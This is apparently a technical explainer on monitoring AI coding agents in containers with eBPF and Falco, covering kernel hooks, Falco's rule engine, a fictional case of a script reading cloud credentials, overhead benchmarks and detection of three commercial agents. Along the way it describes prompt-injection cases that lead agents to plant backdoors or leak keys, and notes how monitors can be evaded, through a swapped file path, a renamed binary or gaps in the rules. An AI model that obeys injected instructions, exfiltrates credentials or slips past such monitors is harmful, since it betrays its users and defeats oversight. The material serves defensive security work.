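# Runtime monitoring of AI workloads in containers with eBPF and Falco

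## Containers, system calls and eBPF

Runtime monitoring records what software does while it runs and checks the record for signs of attack or failure. On Linux servers, much of this happens in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware and handles programs' requests to read files or reach the network. Falco, an open-source security monitor, gathers events from the kernel and compares them with written rules. It can gather them with eBPF, a Linux facility that runs small, checked programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur. The monitored workloads now include AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions, has them executed and reads the results before choosing again. Many of these agents run in containers, which usually share the host's kernel, so a monitor there can observe them.

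### One kernel under many containers

A container is a group of processes with an isolated view of the system. It starts from an image, a package of the files it needs. The bulletin *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017) advises developers to put only the application's own executables and libraries into the image. The host machine's kernel supplies all other operating-system functions, whereas a virtual machine boots its own kernel.

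Two kernel features produce the isolation. The first, namespaces, controls what a process can see. The Linux manual's *namespaces(7)* page defines a namespace as a wrapper around a system-wide resource that gives the processes inside what appears to be their own copy of it. Linux has eight types, covering mount points (and so the visible file tree), process numbers, network devices and ports, user and group identities, the hostname, message queues, certain clocks, and the root directory of control groups. The software that launches a container can request new namespaces with flags on `clone`, the call that creates a process, and the new process starts inside them. Two containers on the same machine can therefore each have a process number 1, their own hostname and a free port 8080.

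The Linux Programmer's Manual's *cgroups(7)* page describes control groups, or cgroups, as hierarchical groups of processes whose use of memory, processor time and other resources the kernel can limit and monitor. According to Chandramouli (2017) in *Security Assurance Requirements for Linux Application Container Deployments*, they are meant to keep one process from taking all the resources and starving the others.

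None of this gives the container a separate operating system. Lecture slides from Université Grenoble Alpes, *Containers Building blocks*, describe the purpose of the design as running many containers on the same kernel. Some resources are not partitioned at all, and Chandramouli gives devices as an example. Namespaces restrict only the view from inside the container. A process with ID 1 in the container also has an ordinary process ID on the host, and the kernel translates between the two. An AlgoMaster tutorial explains that namespaces limit what less privileged processes can see but hide nothing from the kernel or from an administrator with the right permissions.

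So a single monitor in the host's kernel can observe every ordinary container on the machine, including one that started a second ago. It needs no extra library in the image and no cooperation from the application. (Containers that run on a separate kernel are an exception.)

### What a system call reveals

A system call is a program's request to the kernel, for example to open a file, start a program or connect to a network address. A program can do arithmetic in its own memory without a system call, but it needs one to use a disk or a network card. Linux has several hundred system calls, and three of them come up constantly in security monitoring.

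A process starts a new program by calling `execve`, which replaces the program the process was running. The call includes the new program's path and command-line arguments. To run a compiler, for example, a shell first copies itself, and the copy then calls `execve`. A monitor that records both steps can reconstruct the process lineage, the chain of parent processes that links an action to the program that began it.

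`openat` opens a file. The caller gives a path and specifies read or write access, and the kernel returns a number called the file descriptor. Later reads and writes identify the file only by that number, so a monitor has to keep track of which file it refers to. Linux also has a newer variant, `openat2`.

A program calls `connect` to open a connection to an address. For internet traffic, this is a numerical IP address and a port, not a website's name. The call does not show what the program will send once the connection is open.

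*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a research monitor for AI agents, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find and fix a bug in an authentication module. In the kernel, this request becomes a series of `openat2` calls as the agent reads source files, an `execve` for the `gcc` compiler and another for Python when it runs the tests. These calls show what the agent did but not why, a limitation known as the semantic gap. This gap matters less for software whose purpose never changes.

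### How an eBPF program gets into the kernel

eBPF lets an administrator add behaviour to a running kernel without changing the kernel's source code or loading a kernel module. *eBPF Documentation*, the eBPF community's introduction, explains that these were the only two options before eBPF. Changing the source meant persuading the kernel's developers to accept the change, then waiting years for it to reach ordinary machines. A module might break with the next kernel release and could corrupt the kernel it ran in. The name originally stood for "extended Berkeley Packet Filter", after a tool for selecting network traffic, but eBPF now does much more than that and the letters no longer stand for anything.

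A developer normally writes the program in a restricted form of C, and a compiler turns it into bytecode, which consists of compact instructions not tied to any particular processor. A loader then passes the bytecode to the kernel through the `bpf` system call. Unless the administrator has opened eBPF to unprivileged users, the loader must run as root or hold the `CAP_BPF` permission. An ordinary process in a container therefore cannot load its own probe.

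The verifier then checks the program before it can run. The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* page describes two steps. The verifier first checks the program's structure and rejects, for instance, programs with unreachable instructions. It then follows every possible path from the first instruction and tracks what kind of value each register (a storage slot in the processor) would hold. For example, if the program copies a valid memory pointer from one register to another, the verifier marks the second register as a pointer too. If the program adds the pointer to itself, the result is a meaningless address, so the verifier treats it as a plain number, which the program cannot use to access memory.

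The verifier also rejects a program that might run forever. The kernel page says the structural check disallows loops, while *eBPF Documentation* says the verifier accepts a loop if it can establish that the exit condition will become true. The verifier also limits a program's size and complexity and forbids it to read uninitialised variables. These checks are strict because a mistake in the kernel can crash the whole machine, including every container on it.

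Once the program passes verification, a just-in-time compiler usually translates the bytecode into the processor's native instructions, and the loader attaches the program to a hook, a point in the kernel or in an application. The kernel then runs the program each time execution reaches that point. The program can call only a fixed set of kernel helper functions. Some of these return the current process and its cgroup, which a monitor can use to work out which container an event came from.

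The verifier establishes that a program is safe to run but does not check its purpose, so a spying tool could pass as readily as a security tool. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which presents another eBPF monitor for agents, therefore assumes that the kernel, the verifier and the privileged program that loads the monitor are all trustworthy. Its design cannot handle an intruder who gains control of the kernel.

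### Maps and the ring buffer

An eBPF program runs only briefly, so it uses maps to store data it needs to keep after it ends. Maps are data structures in the kernel, such as tables and arrays, that both eBPF programs and ordinary programs can read and write. A monitor might use one to hold the process IDs that belong to an agent, so that it can ignore all other processes on the machine.

The ring buffer is a type of map that carries event records out of the kernel to the monitoring program. All processors can share one buffer, which preserves the order of events even when they happen on different processors. That order matters for lineage because a child process may start on one processor and launch a program on another. Out-of-order records could show the child acting before it existed.

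The buffer has a fixed size. When it is full, an attempt to reserve space for a new record fails at once instead of waiting, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF ring buffer* page. This keeps the monitored machine from stalling, but the record can be lost, so even a kernel monitor that can see every container may have gaps in its record. In *Modern eBPF probe is ready to shine*, Falco developers Terzolo and Jiménez Miras advise that larger buffers can reduce the number of dropped events on a busy system, though very large ones may slow it down.

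### Where a program can attach

The choice of hook determines what a monitor learns and whether it can intervene.

A tracepoint is a hook that kernel developers have placed in the code in advance. When nothing is attached, it adds a tiny time penalty and takes up a few bytes of space, according to Desnoyers in *Using the Linux Kernel Tracepoints*.

A kprobe needs no such preparation. Keniston, Panchamukhi and Hiramatsu write in *Kernel Probes (Kprobes)* that it can be placed on virtually any instruction in the kernel, and that a related type, the return probe, fires when a function finishes. Return probes help separate attempts from results. Cui and colleagues use return-side hooks to avoid recording a read that the kernel refused as one that took place.

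A uprobe does the same job in a program or library outside the kernel. A uprobe on the function that an encryption library uses to send data can capture the unencrypted message, which a record of system calls alone would not show.

The Linux Security Modules (LSM) framework provides hooks at the points where the kernel decides whether to allow an operation. An eBPF program attached to one of these hooks can record the operation, refuse it, or both. The Linux kernel documentation's *LSM BPF Programs* page gives an example that runs when a process tries to change the permissions on a region of its memory. If the region is in the heap, where programs keep data they create as they run, the eBPF program returns the error code for "operation not permitted", which blocks the change.

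### Agents compared with model servers

Zheng and colleagues divide an agent into a language model, a set of tools and a control loop that connects them. The loop sends the user's request to the model, and the model replies with a tool call, which specifies an action such as running a command or reading a file. The agent program carries it out and returns the output to the model, which chooses the next action. This repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or something stops the loop.

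Whatever the tools return becomes part of the model's input, so an attacker can hide instructions in content the agent reads. If the agent follows them as if they came from its user, the attack is called prompt injection. *AgentSight* describes a scenario in which an agent told to tidy up some code searches the web for documentation, lands on a page with a malicious prompt and inserts a backdoor into the code. A log kept by the agent program might show that a script ran successfully, and a system-level monitor might show a shell writing to a file. Both records are accurate, but neither shows that the agent was following the attacker's instructions.

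A model server is much easier to monitor than a coding agent, although both involve a language model. The server runs fixed code that loads the model's weights, waits for requests and returns text. The text may be unpredictable, but the server does not execute it, so its system calls stay within a narrow range. If the server starts a shell, an administrator has good reason to worry. A coding agent may start dozens of shells in an afternoon, download scripts and run new programs as part of its normal work.

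Chandramouli and colleagues describe containers as software that operators deploy and do not change, so a security team can test an image and know that exactly the same software will run in production. Container security relies on this assumption, but agents undercut it because the code that matters may be code the model writes after the image has been tested.

### Before, during and in place of the action

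Static analysis examines code, images or instructions without running them. It takes little compute and can find a malicious script before anyone executes it. Zheng and colleagues claim that a static analyser cannot determine what an agent will do, because the agent's instructions are in natural language and the model turns them into actions only at run time. That seems right for what an agent does in a particular session, but static analysis can still be useful for the fixed parts around the agent, such as the scripts someone installs for it.

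Dynamic analysis runs the software in a test environment and records what it does. It catches behaviour that a reader of the code would miss, but only if the test triggers it. For example, testing an agent only on harmless web pages does not reveal how it would respond to a page containing a hidden prompt.

Runtime detection monitors the real workload and raises an alert when something looks wrong. Its great advantage is that it works on actual inputs, but the damage may also be real, because a file may already have left the system by the time a person reads the alert.

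Enforcement blocks an action before it takes effect. Chandramouli and colleagues recommend enforcing a list of permitted system calls and a list of prohibited ones for each container, with the permitted list based on the type of application inside. The permitted list could be short for a model server, but it is hard to write for an agent because a useful agent needs to open files, start programs and make connections, and an attack may use the same calls.

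### Two meanings of "anomalous"

Security products often promise to detect anomalous behaviour, which can mean two things. An event may be anomalous because it breaks a written rule. For example, someone might write a rule that no shell should start in the container that runs the model server, and the monitor then reports any shell that does. An event may also be anomalous because it departs from a baseline, a description of the workload's normal behaviour, which a system may learn by observing the workload for some days or weeks. The monitor can then report a shell without any rule about shells, because the server has never started one before.

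The tests can give different results. An agent that has spent a month on Python projects will launch an unfamiliar compiler when it gets its first Rust task, which departs from the baseline but may not breach any rule. An agent that reads a password file every morning for a legitimate reason may breach a rule daily while staying well within its baseline. Anything that happens during the learning period also becomes part of the baseline, including an attack already under way.

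A person can read a rule and see why an alert fired, but whoever writes the rule has to anticipate the form an action will take. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a filter that watches only `git` commands and so misses an agent that uses `curl` and a shell to much the same effect.

Falco mainly works by checking events against written rules. An alert therefore means that an event matched a rule, whether or not the event was unusual for that workload. If an agent does something it has never done before and no rule covers it, Falco raises no alert.

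## How Falco turns a system call into an alert

The security company Sysdig created Falco and in 2018 brought it to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts open-source projects for running software in containers. The CNCF gave Falco "graduated" status, its highest maturity level, on 29 February 2024, according to *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces Falco Graduation* (2024).

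Falco's kernel driver, usually an eBPF probe, records the system call. The libscap library fetches the record, and a second library, libsinsp, adds details about the process and its container. The rule engine then compares the result with Falco's rules and sends an alert if one matches.

In this section's fictional example, a coding agent runs in a container named `coding-agent`, and its user has asked it to find out why a deployment test fails. The agent starts a shell, which starts `python3 check_env.py`. The script then opens `.aws/credentials`, a file where Amazon's cloud tools store access keys. This could be part of debugging or the first step of a theft, and the owner of the keys would probably want to know either way.

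### One record from the kernel

The script calls `openat` with the path and a request for read access. The kernel finds the file, checks the permissions and returns a file descriptor, in this case 3. Falco's probe runs as the call finishes and writes a record to the ring buffer. The record contains the type of call, the path, the requested access, the returned descriptor and the ID of the calling thread.

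Older versions of Falco wrote two records for each system call, one when it started and one when it ended. Falco's design proposal *Disable support for syscall enter events* (2024) argued that the second record could carry everything in the first, and that Falco was dropping events because it had too many to process. Version 0.42.0, released in October 2025, stopped writing the first record. According to its release notes, this nearly halved the number of events that the part of Falco outside the kernel has to handle.

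A probe that waits until the end of a call can record the wrong path. The path is stored in the calling program's memory, and a malicious program can use a second thread to overwrite it after the kernel has read it. The kernel would open the credentials file, but the probe would read a harmless name. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use attack. To counter it, Falco still runs eBPF programs at the start of a few calls and keeps the data they collect in the kernel until the call ends. The 2024 proposal lists `open`, `creat`, `openat` and `openat2` for this approach. For `connect`, the probe can take the address from the kernel's own data. The developers describe hooks deeper in the kernel as the long-term fix.

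The move to exit-only events can also break old rules. Many contain the field `evt.dir`, which used to select either the start or the end of a call. Since 0.42.0, a rule that selects the start never fires, although Falco prints a warning when it loads the rule. Version 0.42.0 also mistakenly dropped the path that a program passes to `execve`, which the developers restored in 0.43.0. If that path is a symbolic link, it can differ from the path of the program that actually runs.

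The finished record stays in the ring buffer until Falco reads it. An earlier design, the perf buffer, gave each processor a separate region of memory, so developers had to choose between large regions that were mostly empty and small ones that overflowed during bursts of events. Falco's *Modern BPF probe* (2022), the proposal for the current probe, notes that a shared ring buffer uses memory better but that, at Falco's event rates, many processors would compete to write to it. Falco counts the events it loses when the buffer is full.

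The remaining steps run outside the kernel. Douglas (2025), who works at Sysdig, describes libscap as the low-level library that communicates with the driver, controls the capture and retrieves the events. It also reads and writes trace files, so an investigator can replay a recording later.

### Adding the process and the container

So far the record contains little more than a thread number, a relative path and a descriptor. A rule about agents also depends on which program made the call and in which container.

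libsinsp gets the first part from a table of running processes, which it updates from the event stream. When the shell started Python, the resulting events gave libsinsp the new process's command line and its parent. The table also holds each process's working directory. The script was working in `/home/dev`, so libsinsp can turn `.aws/credentials` into a full path.

Falco can miss the event that introduces a process, either because it dropped the event or because it started after the process did, as when someone starts Falco after the agent. libsinsp then has to look the process up. Before version 0.44.0, it did this by parsing text files in `/proc`, a directory through which the kernel presents information about running processes. Version 0.44.0 made the parsing more efficient and added a faster method for machines that use the modern eBPF probe. This method uses BPF iterators, which are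 eBPF programs that walk through the kernel's own lists of processes and open files and return the details directly. According to the release notes, Falco 0.44.0 should start faster on busy machines and recover from dropped events with less overhead. Neither method works if the process has already ended, and an agent's shell commands often last only a fraction of a second.

The kernel has control groups and namespaces but doesn't record that this container is named `coding-agent`. Since version 0.41.0, Falco has used its container plugin to get the name and image from the container runtime, the software that starts and manages containers. This dependence on outside software has caused crashes. With a newer version of the containerd runtime, the plugin could repeatedly crash, taking Falco down with it, until the developers fixed the fault for 0.44.0.

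With the details filled in, the event has these fields, among others:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `evt.type` | `openat` | System call |
| `evt.is_open_read` | `true` | The caller asked for read access |
| `fd.num` | `3` | File descriptor that the kernel returned |
| `fd.name` | `/home/dev/.aws/credentials` | Full path of the file |
| `proc.name` | `python3` | Name of the process |
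| `proc.exepath` | `/usr/bin/python3.12` | Program file that the process runs |
| `proc.cmdline` | `python3 check_env.py` | Command line |
| `proc.pname` | `bash` | Parent process |
| `proc.aname[2]` | `agent` | Grandparent process |
| `user.name` | `dev` | User account |
| `container.name` | `coding-agent` | Container |

The last three process fields give the lineage from the agent to the script. Recognising a particular agent product by its processes is a separate problem.

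### A complete rule

A Falco rule consists of a name, a condition on such fields, and the message and priority of the alert it raises. Administrators write rules in YAML, a text format that shows structure by indentation. The rule below covers the credentials file but exempts `upload-report`, a program the agent's owner installed to send test results to cloud storage.

```yaml
- list: cloud_credential_files
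  items:
    - /home/dev/.aws/credentials
    - /home/dev/.config/gcloud/application_default_credentials.json

- macro: opened_for_reading
  condition: >
    (evt.type in (open, openat, openat2)
    and evt.is_open_read = true
    and fd.num >= 0)

- rule: Cloud Credentials Opened in Agent Container
  desc: A program in the agent's container opened a cloud-credentials file
  condition: >
    opened_for_reading
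    and container.name = coding-agent
    and fd.name in (cloud_credential_files)
  exceptions:
    - name: permitted_readers
      fields: proc.exepath
      comps: in
      values:
        - /opt/tools/upload-report
  output: >
    Cloud credentials opened in agent container
    (file=%fd.name command=%proc.cmdline parent=%proc.pname
    grandparent=%proc.aname[2] user=%user.name container=%container.name)
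  priority: WARNING
```

A list is a named collection of values, here the paths of two credential files. A macro is a named piece of a condition that several rules can share. Falco's stock rules include `open_read`, a macro that matches the opening of a file for reading, but the example defines its own macro so that every term is visible.

An exception specifies a field, a comparison and the values to excuse. Falco adds it to the end of the rule's condition as an "and not" term. An administrator could write that term by hand, but a separate exception is easier to find and extend. The priority labels the alert on a scale from debug to emergency and does not affect whether the rule matches. In the output, Falco replaces each field name that follows a percent sign with the field's value.

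Once Falco has filled in the macro, the list and the exception, the condition looks like this:

```
(evt.type in (open, openat, openat2)
 and evt.is_open_read = true
 and fd.num >= 0)
and container.name = coding-agent
and fd.name in (/home/dev/.aws/credentials,
    /home/dev/.config/gcloud/application_default_credentials.json)
and not proc.exepath in (/opt/tools/upload-report)
```

### The script and the permitted reader

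The Python script called `openat`, one of the three opening calls, and asked for read access, so the first two terms are true. The kernel returned descriptor 3, so `fd.num >= 0` is also true. (If the kernel had refused access, this term would be false and Falco would not raise an alert. Detecting failed attempts requires a separate rule.) The container's name matches, and the file's full path is in the list.

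That leaves the exception. The process runs `/usr/bin/python3.12`, which is not a permitted reader, so the comparison is false and the "not" in front makes the term true. Every term now holds, and Falco raises the alert:

```
14:32:07.481902113: Warning Cloud credentials opened in agent container (file=/home/dev/.aws/credentials command=python3 check_env.py parent=bash grandparent=agent user=dev container=coding-agent)
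```

The alert shows which script opened the file and that the agent's shell launched the script. It does not show why the script opened the file or whether the keys were sent anywhere. A later `connect` call by the same process would suggest that they were, but would not prove it.

An hour later the agent runs `/opt/tools/upload-report`, which opens the same file in the same container. Every term in the condition has the same value as before except the last. This program's path is in the list of permitted readers, so the comparison is true and the "not" makes the term false. The whole condition is therefore false, and Falco raises no alert.

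The exception matches the program's full path because matching on `proc.name` would exempt any program called `upload-report`, and an agent could copy Python to a file with that name. With the full path, the agent would have to replace the file in `/opt/tools`, which it cannot do if it runs as an ordinary user and the administrator owns that directory. The exception still applies whatever the program does with the keys, so this rule will not fire if a prompt injection causes the agent to run `upload-report` with an attacker's storage address.

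### Stock rules and their maturity

Few administrators write all their own rules. According to *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), Falco 0.40 had about 100 default rules in roughly a dozen groups, such as interactive shells, sensitive files, writes to privileged directories, persistence (ways for an intruder to survive a restart) and outbound connections. Some rules use events from cloud services or from Kubernetes, which many companies use to manage containers, so system calls alone cannot trigger them.

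The maintainers label stock rules by maturity. Stable rules suit most installations, incubating rules serve narrower purposes, sandbox rules are experimental, and deprecated rules are being phased out. A standard installation includes only the stable rules, so administrators have to add any others they want.

Several of Falco's stock rules are directly relevant to agents. "Read sensitive file untrusted" fires when an unexpected program opens a file such as `/etc/shadow`, which stores a Linux machine's hashed passwords. "Run shell untrusted" fires when a shell starts where it should not. Another rule fires when shell history is deleted or renamed, which an intruder might do to hide their activity.

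Version 0.44.0, released in May 2026, added the rule "Network Tool Executed During NPM Package Install". JavaScript packages can include scripts that run automatically during installation, and attackers have used these to download malware. The rule fires when such a script launches a network tool, whether the package manager is `npm`, `yarn`, `pnpm` or `bun`. It seems well suited to coding agents, which often install packages and rarely read them first. But it would presumably not fire when the agent itself runs `curl`, because no install script is involved.

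The same release added six sandbox rules. One of them, "Known Cryptominer Process Executed", looks for programs that use a machine's processors to earn cryptocurrency. It depends on recognising the program, so a renamed or newly written miner may well escape it. Another, "Container Access to Host Sensitive Paths", covers containers that reach the host's files. The other four cover privileged containers that access devices, and web servers that start shells or other suspicious programs.

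Stock rules need continual upkeep. In Falco 0.44.0, the maintainers exempted a database manager from the shell rule and a rootkit scanner from one of the sensitive-file rules, and added several more programs to a list of trusted Kubernetes containers. These ordinary programs had triggered or could trigger false alarms. Administrators can switch stock rules on and off by name. The release notes for 0.38.0 give a configuration that disables every rule and then enables two.

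### Mistakes and tests

A rule can load without errors and still be useless. For example, a sample rule in Falco's notes for 0.42.0 reports any file opened for reading under `/etc/`. The rule demonstrates the syntax, but most Linux programs read something in `/etc` when they start, so on a real machine it would produce a very large number of alerts.

Other mistakes are harder to spot. Version 0.44.0 introduced `anyof` and `allof`, which apply one comparison to a whole list. To match processes that are neither `sshd` nor `sudo`, a rule should use `proc.name != allof (sshd, sudo)`. The version with `anyof` looks just as natural, but it is true whenever the name differs from at least one item in the list. That makes it true for every process, even `sshd`, because `sshd` differs from `sudo`.

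Before version 0.44.0, Falco silently ignored unknown keys in a rule. If the credentials rule had contained `exception` instead of `exceptions`, it would have loaded without the exception, and every run of `upload-report` would have raised an alert. Falco now rejects rules with unknown keys.

Falco's maintainers have themselves shipped rules that did not work. Two stock rules for known flaws in `sudo` and Polkit, programs that grant administrator rights, failed to fire because they checked the current user ID. Both programs switch to the administrator's identity as they start, so that ID no longer pointed to the ordinary user behind the attack. The corrected rules in 0.44.0 check the ID with which the user logged in, which does not change. According to the release notes for that version, some fields for identifying container health checks had also been broken for more than six years on containerd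 and CRI-O, two widely used runtimes. This may have gone unnoticed because no official rule used those fields.

Falco's developers provide a testing tool, the event generator, to catch such failures. It performs suspicious actions so that an administrator can check that Falco reports them. The version that accompanies Falco 0.44.0 can run tests from a written description, in which the tester lists a series of steps, such as starting a chain of processes or opening a file, and names the rule that should fire. The tool carries out the steps and reports whether the rule fired. Steps can use values from earlier ones. For example, a read can use the file descriptor returned by an earlier open.

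Someone testing the credentials rule should reproduce the chain from shell to Python, open a dummy credentials file and check that Falco raises an alert. They should also run `upload-report` and check that no alert appears. These tests would show only that the rule works for the events its author had in mind.

### Releases and drivers

The newest version in Falco's release index is 0.45.2, which updates security certificates and software dependencies and includes the reliability fixes from 0.45.1. Version 0.45.0 let rule conditions match raw bytes and added ways to check and control how Falco reloads its configuration. It also fixed faults in package upgrades and container metadata.

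Falco can use either of two drivers, the modern eBPF probe or a kernel module. The probe uses CO-RE ("compile once, run everywhere"), so one compiled probe works on many kernel versions. The Falco project recommends the kernel module for kernels too old to support the modern probe. The module collects much the same events, but without the verifier's protection.

Until recently, Falco also had an older eBPF probe that administrators often had to compile for each kernel. The release notes for 0.43.0 list it as deprecated, and 0.44.0 removed it, along with a separate engine for gVisor, a container system that does not pass programs' system calls straight to the host's kernel. Falco will not start if its configuration still contains settings for the removed parts, so administrators should check for these before upgrading from an older version. Drivers from 0.43.0 do not work with 0.44.0, so the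 driver and the main Falco program have to be upgraded together.

### What monitoring costs

Falco's probe adds a little work to each system call, so the overhead depends on how many calls the machine makes. A benchmark in the 2024 proposal to drop entry events shows how large this overhead can be. A developer ran Redis, an in-memory database, on a cloud machine with eight processors. A load generator sent it a million simple requests of each type while the modern eBPF probe collected different sets of system calls. The table gives the results for requests that fetch a value, with percentages calculated from the published figures.

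| System calls collected | Events passed to the monitor | Requests per second | Change | Time spent in eBPF programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No probe | – | 64,371 | – | – |
| None of those Redis makes | 0 | 56,776 | −12% | 26.5 seconds |
| `sendto` and `recvfrom` | 44 million | 48,685 | −24% | 54.8 seconds |
| Fifteen common calls | 419 million | 42,061 | −35% | 146.5 seconds |

In the second row, Redis lost about an eighth of its speed even though the probe collected nothing. The eBPF programs still ran at the start and end of every system call, if only to filter it out.

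The 35% loss, which would rule out monitoring for many services, was close to a worst case because Redis does very little work per request and makes many system calls. About half of the calls in the last run only fetched the time, which programs on many machines can read without a system call. The benchmark also predates Falco 0.42.0, which stopped collecting an event at the start of each call. However, the developer used a small test program, `scap-open`, instead of all of Falco, so the figures exclude the overhead of evaluating rules. The results come from Falco's own project, but the proposal includes the commands and raw output, so others can repeat the test.

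A different monitor with a similar design had much lower overhead under other loads. *BEACON* (2025), a paper on generating security policies for containers, reports a test of its eBPF collection alone, which hooks system calls and uses a ring buffer. Across two web servers and two databases, one of them Redis, throughput fell by 5.6% on average and relative processor use rose by 0.8% to 9%. These figures are weak evidence about Falco itself, but they suggest that the approach can have low overhead when each request involves more work.

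Neither test involved an AI agent. An agent spends much of its time waiting for a model to reply, and it makes few system calls while it waits. A large software build would be a harder test because it involves thousands of short-lived processes and file reads. Since version 0.35.0, administrators have been able to reduce Falco's overhead by choosing which system calls it collects, but a rule about a call outside that set can never match.

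### After the alert

Falco can write alerts to a log or send them over HTTP to another program. Many users send them to Falcosidekick, a companion program that forwards them to chat services, databases and security systems. Since version 0.42.0, a rule can also start recording system calls when it fires. With a ten-second recording, the owner of the credentials file could see whether the Python script opened a connection straight after reading the keys. Recording is still experimental, and administrators have to turn it on. Version 0.44.0 added a limit on the size of each recording file, which is useful if a rule fires too often.

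Falco does not stop the action it reports. CNCF's *Cloud Native Live*, an introduction to the project, compares it to a security camera. In the example, the script already has an open descriptor for the credentials file by the time the probe writes its record. That record must then pass through libsinsp, the rule engine and the output before anyone can respond, and a script can send a short key to another machine in milliseconds.

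A separate component has to act on the alert. The Falco project has one, Falco Talon, which Douglas (2024) lists among the project's main recent additions. CNCF's *Managing threat intelligence in Falco* (2024) suggests that a response might cut a container's group off from the network or switch on more detailed logging. It also warns that overaggressive rules can disrupt normal work. A false alarm that triggers a network block may halt the agent halfway through a legitimate deployment, whereas one that is only logged wastes a few minutes of someone's time.

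Automatic isolation could still limit the damage in the credentials case if the script waits before sending the keys or goes on to read other files. If the script has already sent the keys, the owner has to revoke them. Blocking the read requires enforcement. The Falco project built Prempti for this purpose, and it applies Falco's rule engine to a coding agent's tool calls instead of its system calls.

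## Three coding agents recorded at the system-call level

The credentials rule in the previous section identified its agent by container name, which works only if the agent has its own container. Many coding agents run alongside other software on developers' laptops or in build systems, where a monitor first has to work out which processes belong to the agent. Sysdig's threat researchers studied this problem by recording three widely used agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI. *AI coding agents are running on your machines* (Hernández and Lo Prete, 2026) describes the recordings and the detection rules developed from them.

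Sysdig sells these detection rules as part of its commercial product, Sysdig Secure. Anyone can check the technical description by recording the same agents, but it is harder to check how well the rules work. The post gives no detection or false-positive rates. In a press release on the same day, 23 March 2026, Sysdig (2026) said it had designed the detections to reduce false positives, but gave no figures.

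### Three kinds of executable

The researchers ran each agent in a test environment and captured its system calls with Sysdig's software and Falco. The three agents looked quite different in the process table.

| Agent | Program that runs | Configuration directory |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A bundled executable for Bun, a JavaScript runtime, at a path that depends on the installation | `~/.claude/` |
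| Gemini CLI | A script that runs on the machine's shared copy of Node.js, another JavaScript runtime | `~/.gemini/` |
| Codex CLI | A standalone executable, compiled from Rust, at its own path | `~/.codex/` |

The agents' configuration directories contain settings, session data and the tokens that give access to the model. Any process running under the same user account can read them. The agents usually have all of that user's permissions, limited only by their own approval prompts and sandboxes.

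Hernández and Lo Prete argue that such controls are weak because they run inside the agent program, so a manipulated agent may be able to switch them off. This is their main reason for putting the monitor in the kernel. The argument is weaker for an agent in a container, because the kernel enforces the container's limits whatever the agent does to its own settings.

### One answer, 64 `execve` events

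Below the top-level program, the agents' process trees are similar. Each agent keeps a connection open to the model's API and starts a short-lived shell for each command.

In one captured session, an agent ran its control loop five times in 10 seconds. Each time, it started a new `bash` shell to run a single command, then contacted the API before starting the next shell. The developer saw one response, while the monitor recorded 64 `execve` events, several outbound HTTPS connections and a process tree several levels deep.

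That comes to about 13 `execve` events per iteration. Hernández and Lo Prete don't name the agent or the task, or break the total down, so the session may not be typical. But a single shell command can easily start a dozen programs. For example, `make test` may launch a compiler for each source file and then a test runner. Some of the 64 events may also have come from helper programs that the agent started for its own use.

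A log of the agent's tool calls would presumably have contained five entries for this session. If a program deep in the process tree had opened a credentials file, the log might have included only the harmless-looking command at the top.

### Finding the agent among the processes

A rule about agents needs a way to distinguish an agent's actions from those of other programs. For example, Gemini CLI's `-y` option lets it carry out tool calls without asking for approval, but in many other programs `-y` just answers yes to a routine question. A rule that looked only for `-y` would fire every time an administrator ran `apt install -y`.

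For Codex CLI, the executable's path is a good start. For Gemini CLI, the path identifies only Node.js, which could also be running a web server, so the rule also has to check which script Node.js is running. *GenAI CLI Started with Unsafe Permission Bypass*, a public rule from Elastic, another security vendor, treats a process as Gemini CLI if it has that agent's name, or if it is Node.js with `@google/gemini-cli` or a path ending in `/gemini` among its arguments. For Claude Code, Elastic's rule checks the process name and several installation directories. It also checks for Node.js with the agent's package name, presumably because some installations run that way. A rule writer therefore has to know how each agent is installed and update the rule when that changes.

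Path and arguments identify only the top of the tree. For everything below it, the monitor needs process lineage. Suppose that Gemini CLI runs a project's tests:

```
node /usr/local/bin/gemini
└── bash -c "make test"
    └── make test
        └── python3 run_tests.py
```

If the Python script opens a credentials file, the event carries the path of an ordinary Python interpreter, whose parent is `make`. Neither process identifies the agent, so a monitor has to go up the chain to the `node` process and check its arguments to attribute the read to Gemini CLI. The depth of the chain varies by command, so a rule that looks only at the parent or grandparent will miss some actions. Linux also assigns a new parent to a running process if its original parent exits, so a monitor that looks up the lineage later may no longer find the agent.

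Containers allow a much simpler method. *Agentic AI tooling* (Magallon, 2026), another Sysdig post, gives a sample Falco rule that applies to any container whose image name includes `ai-agent`. The rule covers every process in the container, however deep in the tree, and requires no knowledge of Bun or Node.js. But it depends on people naming their images consistently, and it attributes to the agent anything a developer does from a shell in the same container.

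### Four behaviours

Sysdig's March rules detect four behaviours, which Hernández and Lo Prete call high-confidence indicators. A rule may show with high confidence that a behaviour occurred, but each of the four also occurs when nothing is wrong.

The installation rule fires when a package manager, download tool or installer script starts a process that matches the known signs of an agent installation. An alert means someone is probably installing an agent on that machine, usually a developer who wants the tool for work. The researchers describe the rule as informational. A company that allows agents can use the alerts to keep an inventory, while one that forbids them on its servers can treat every alert as a breach of policy.

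This rule can miss an agent that came with a container's image, because the agent was installed when the image was built, perhaps on a machine without a monitor. Static analysis can detect such agents. According to Sysdig's *SaaS* release notes for 4 November 2026, its command-line scanner can now recognise copies of Claude Code installed with the native installer.

Sysdig's second rule fires when a process outside the agent's own family reads or writes files in the agent's configuration directory. The directory holds tokens that may give a thief access to the model, past conversations and sometimes billing. Hernández and Lo Prete suggest that stolen tokens would also give attackers a ready-made command channel like the one used by SesameOp, malware that Microsoft's incident responders documented in July 2025. SesameOp received its commands through an OpenAI API, so its traffic went to a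 legitimate service.

An alert from this rule shows that another program accessed the directory, but not that it copied a token or sent one anywhere. A backup program that reads every file in a home directory can trigger the rule, as can a developer who opens the agent's settings in a text editor. This rule, too, depends on process lineage. If Codex CLI reads Claude Code's directory, the rule for Claude Code should fire. If a prompt injection makes Claude Code read its own token, the rule does not apply because the process belongs to Claude Code's own process family.

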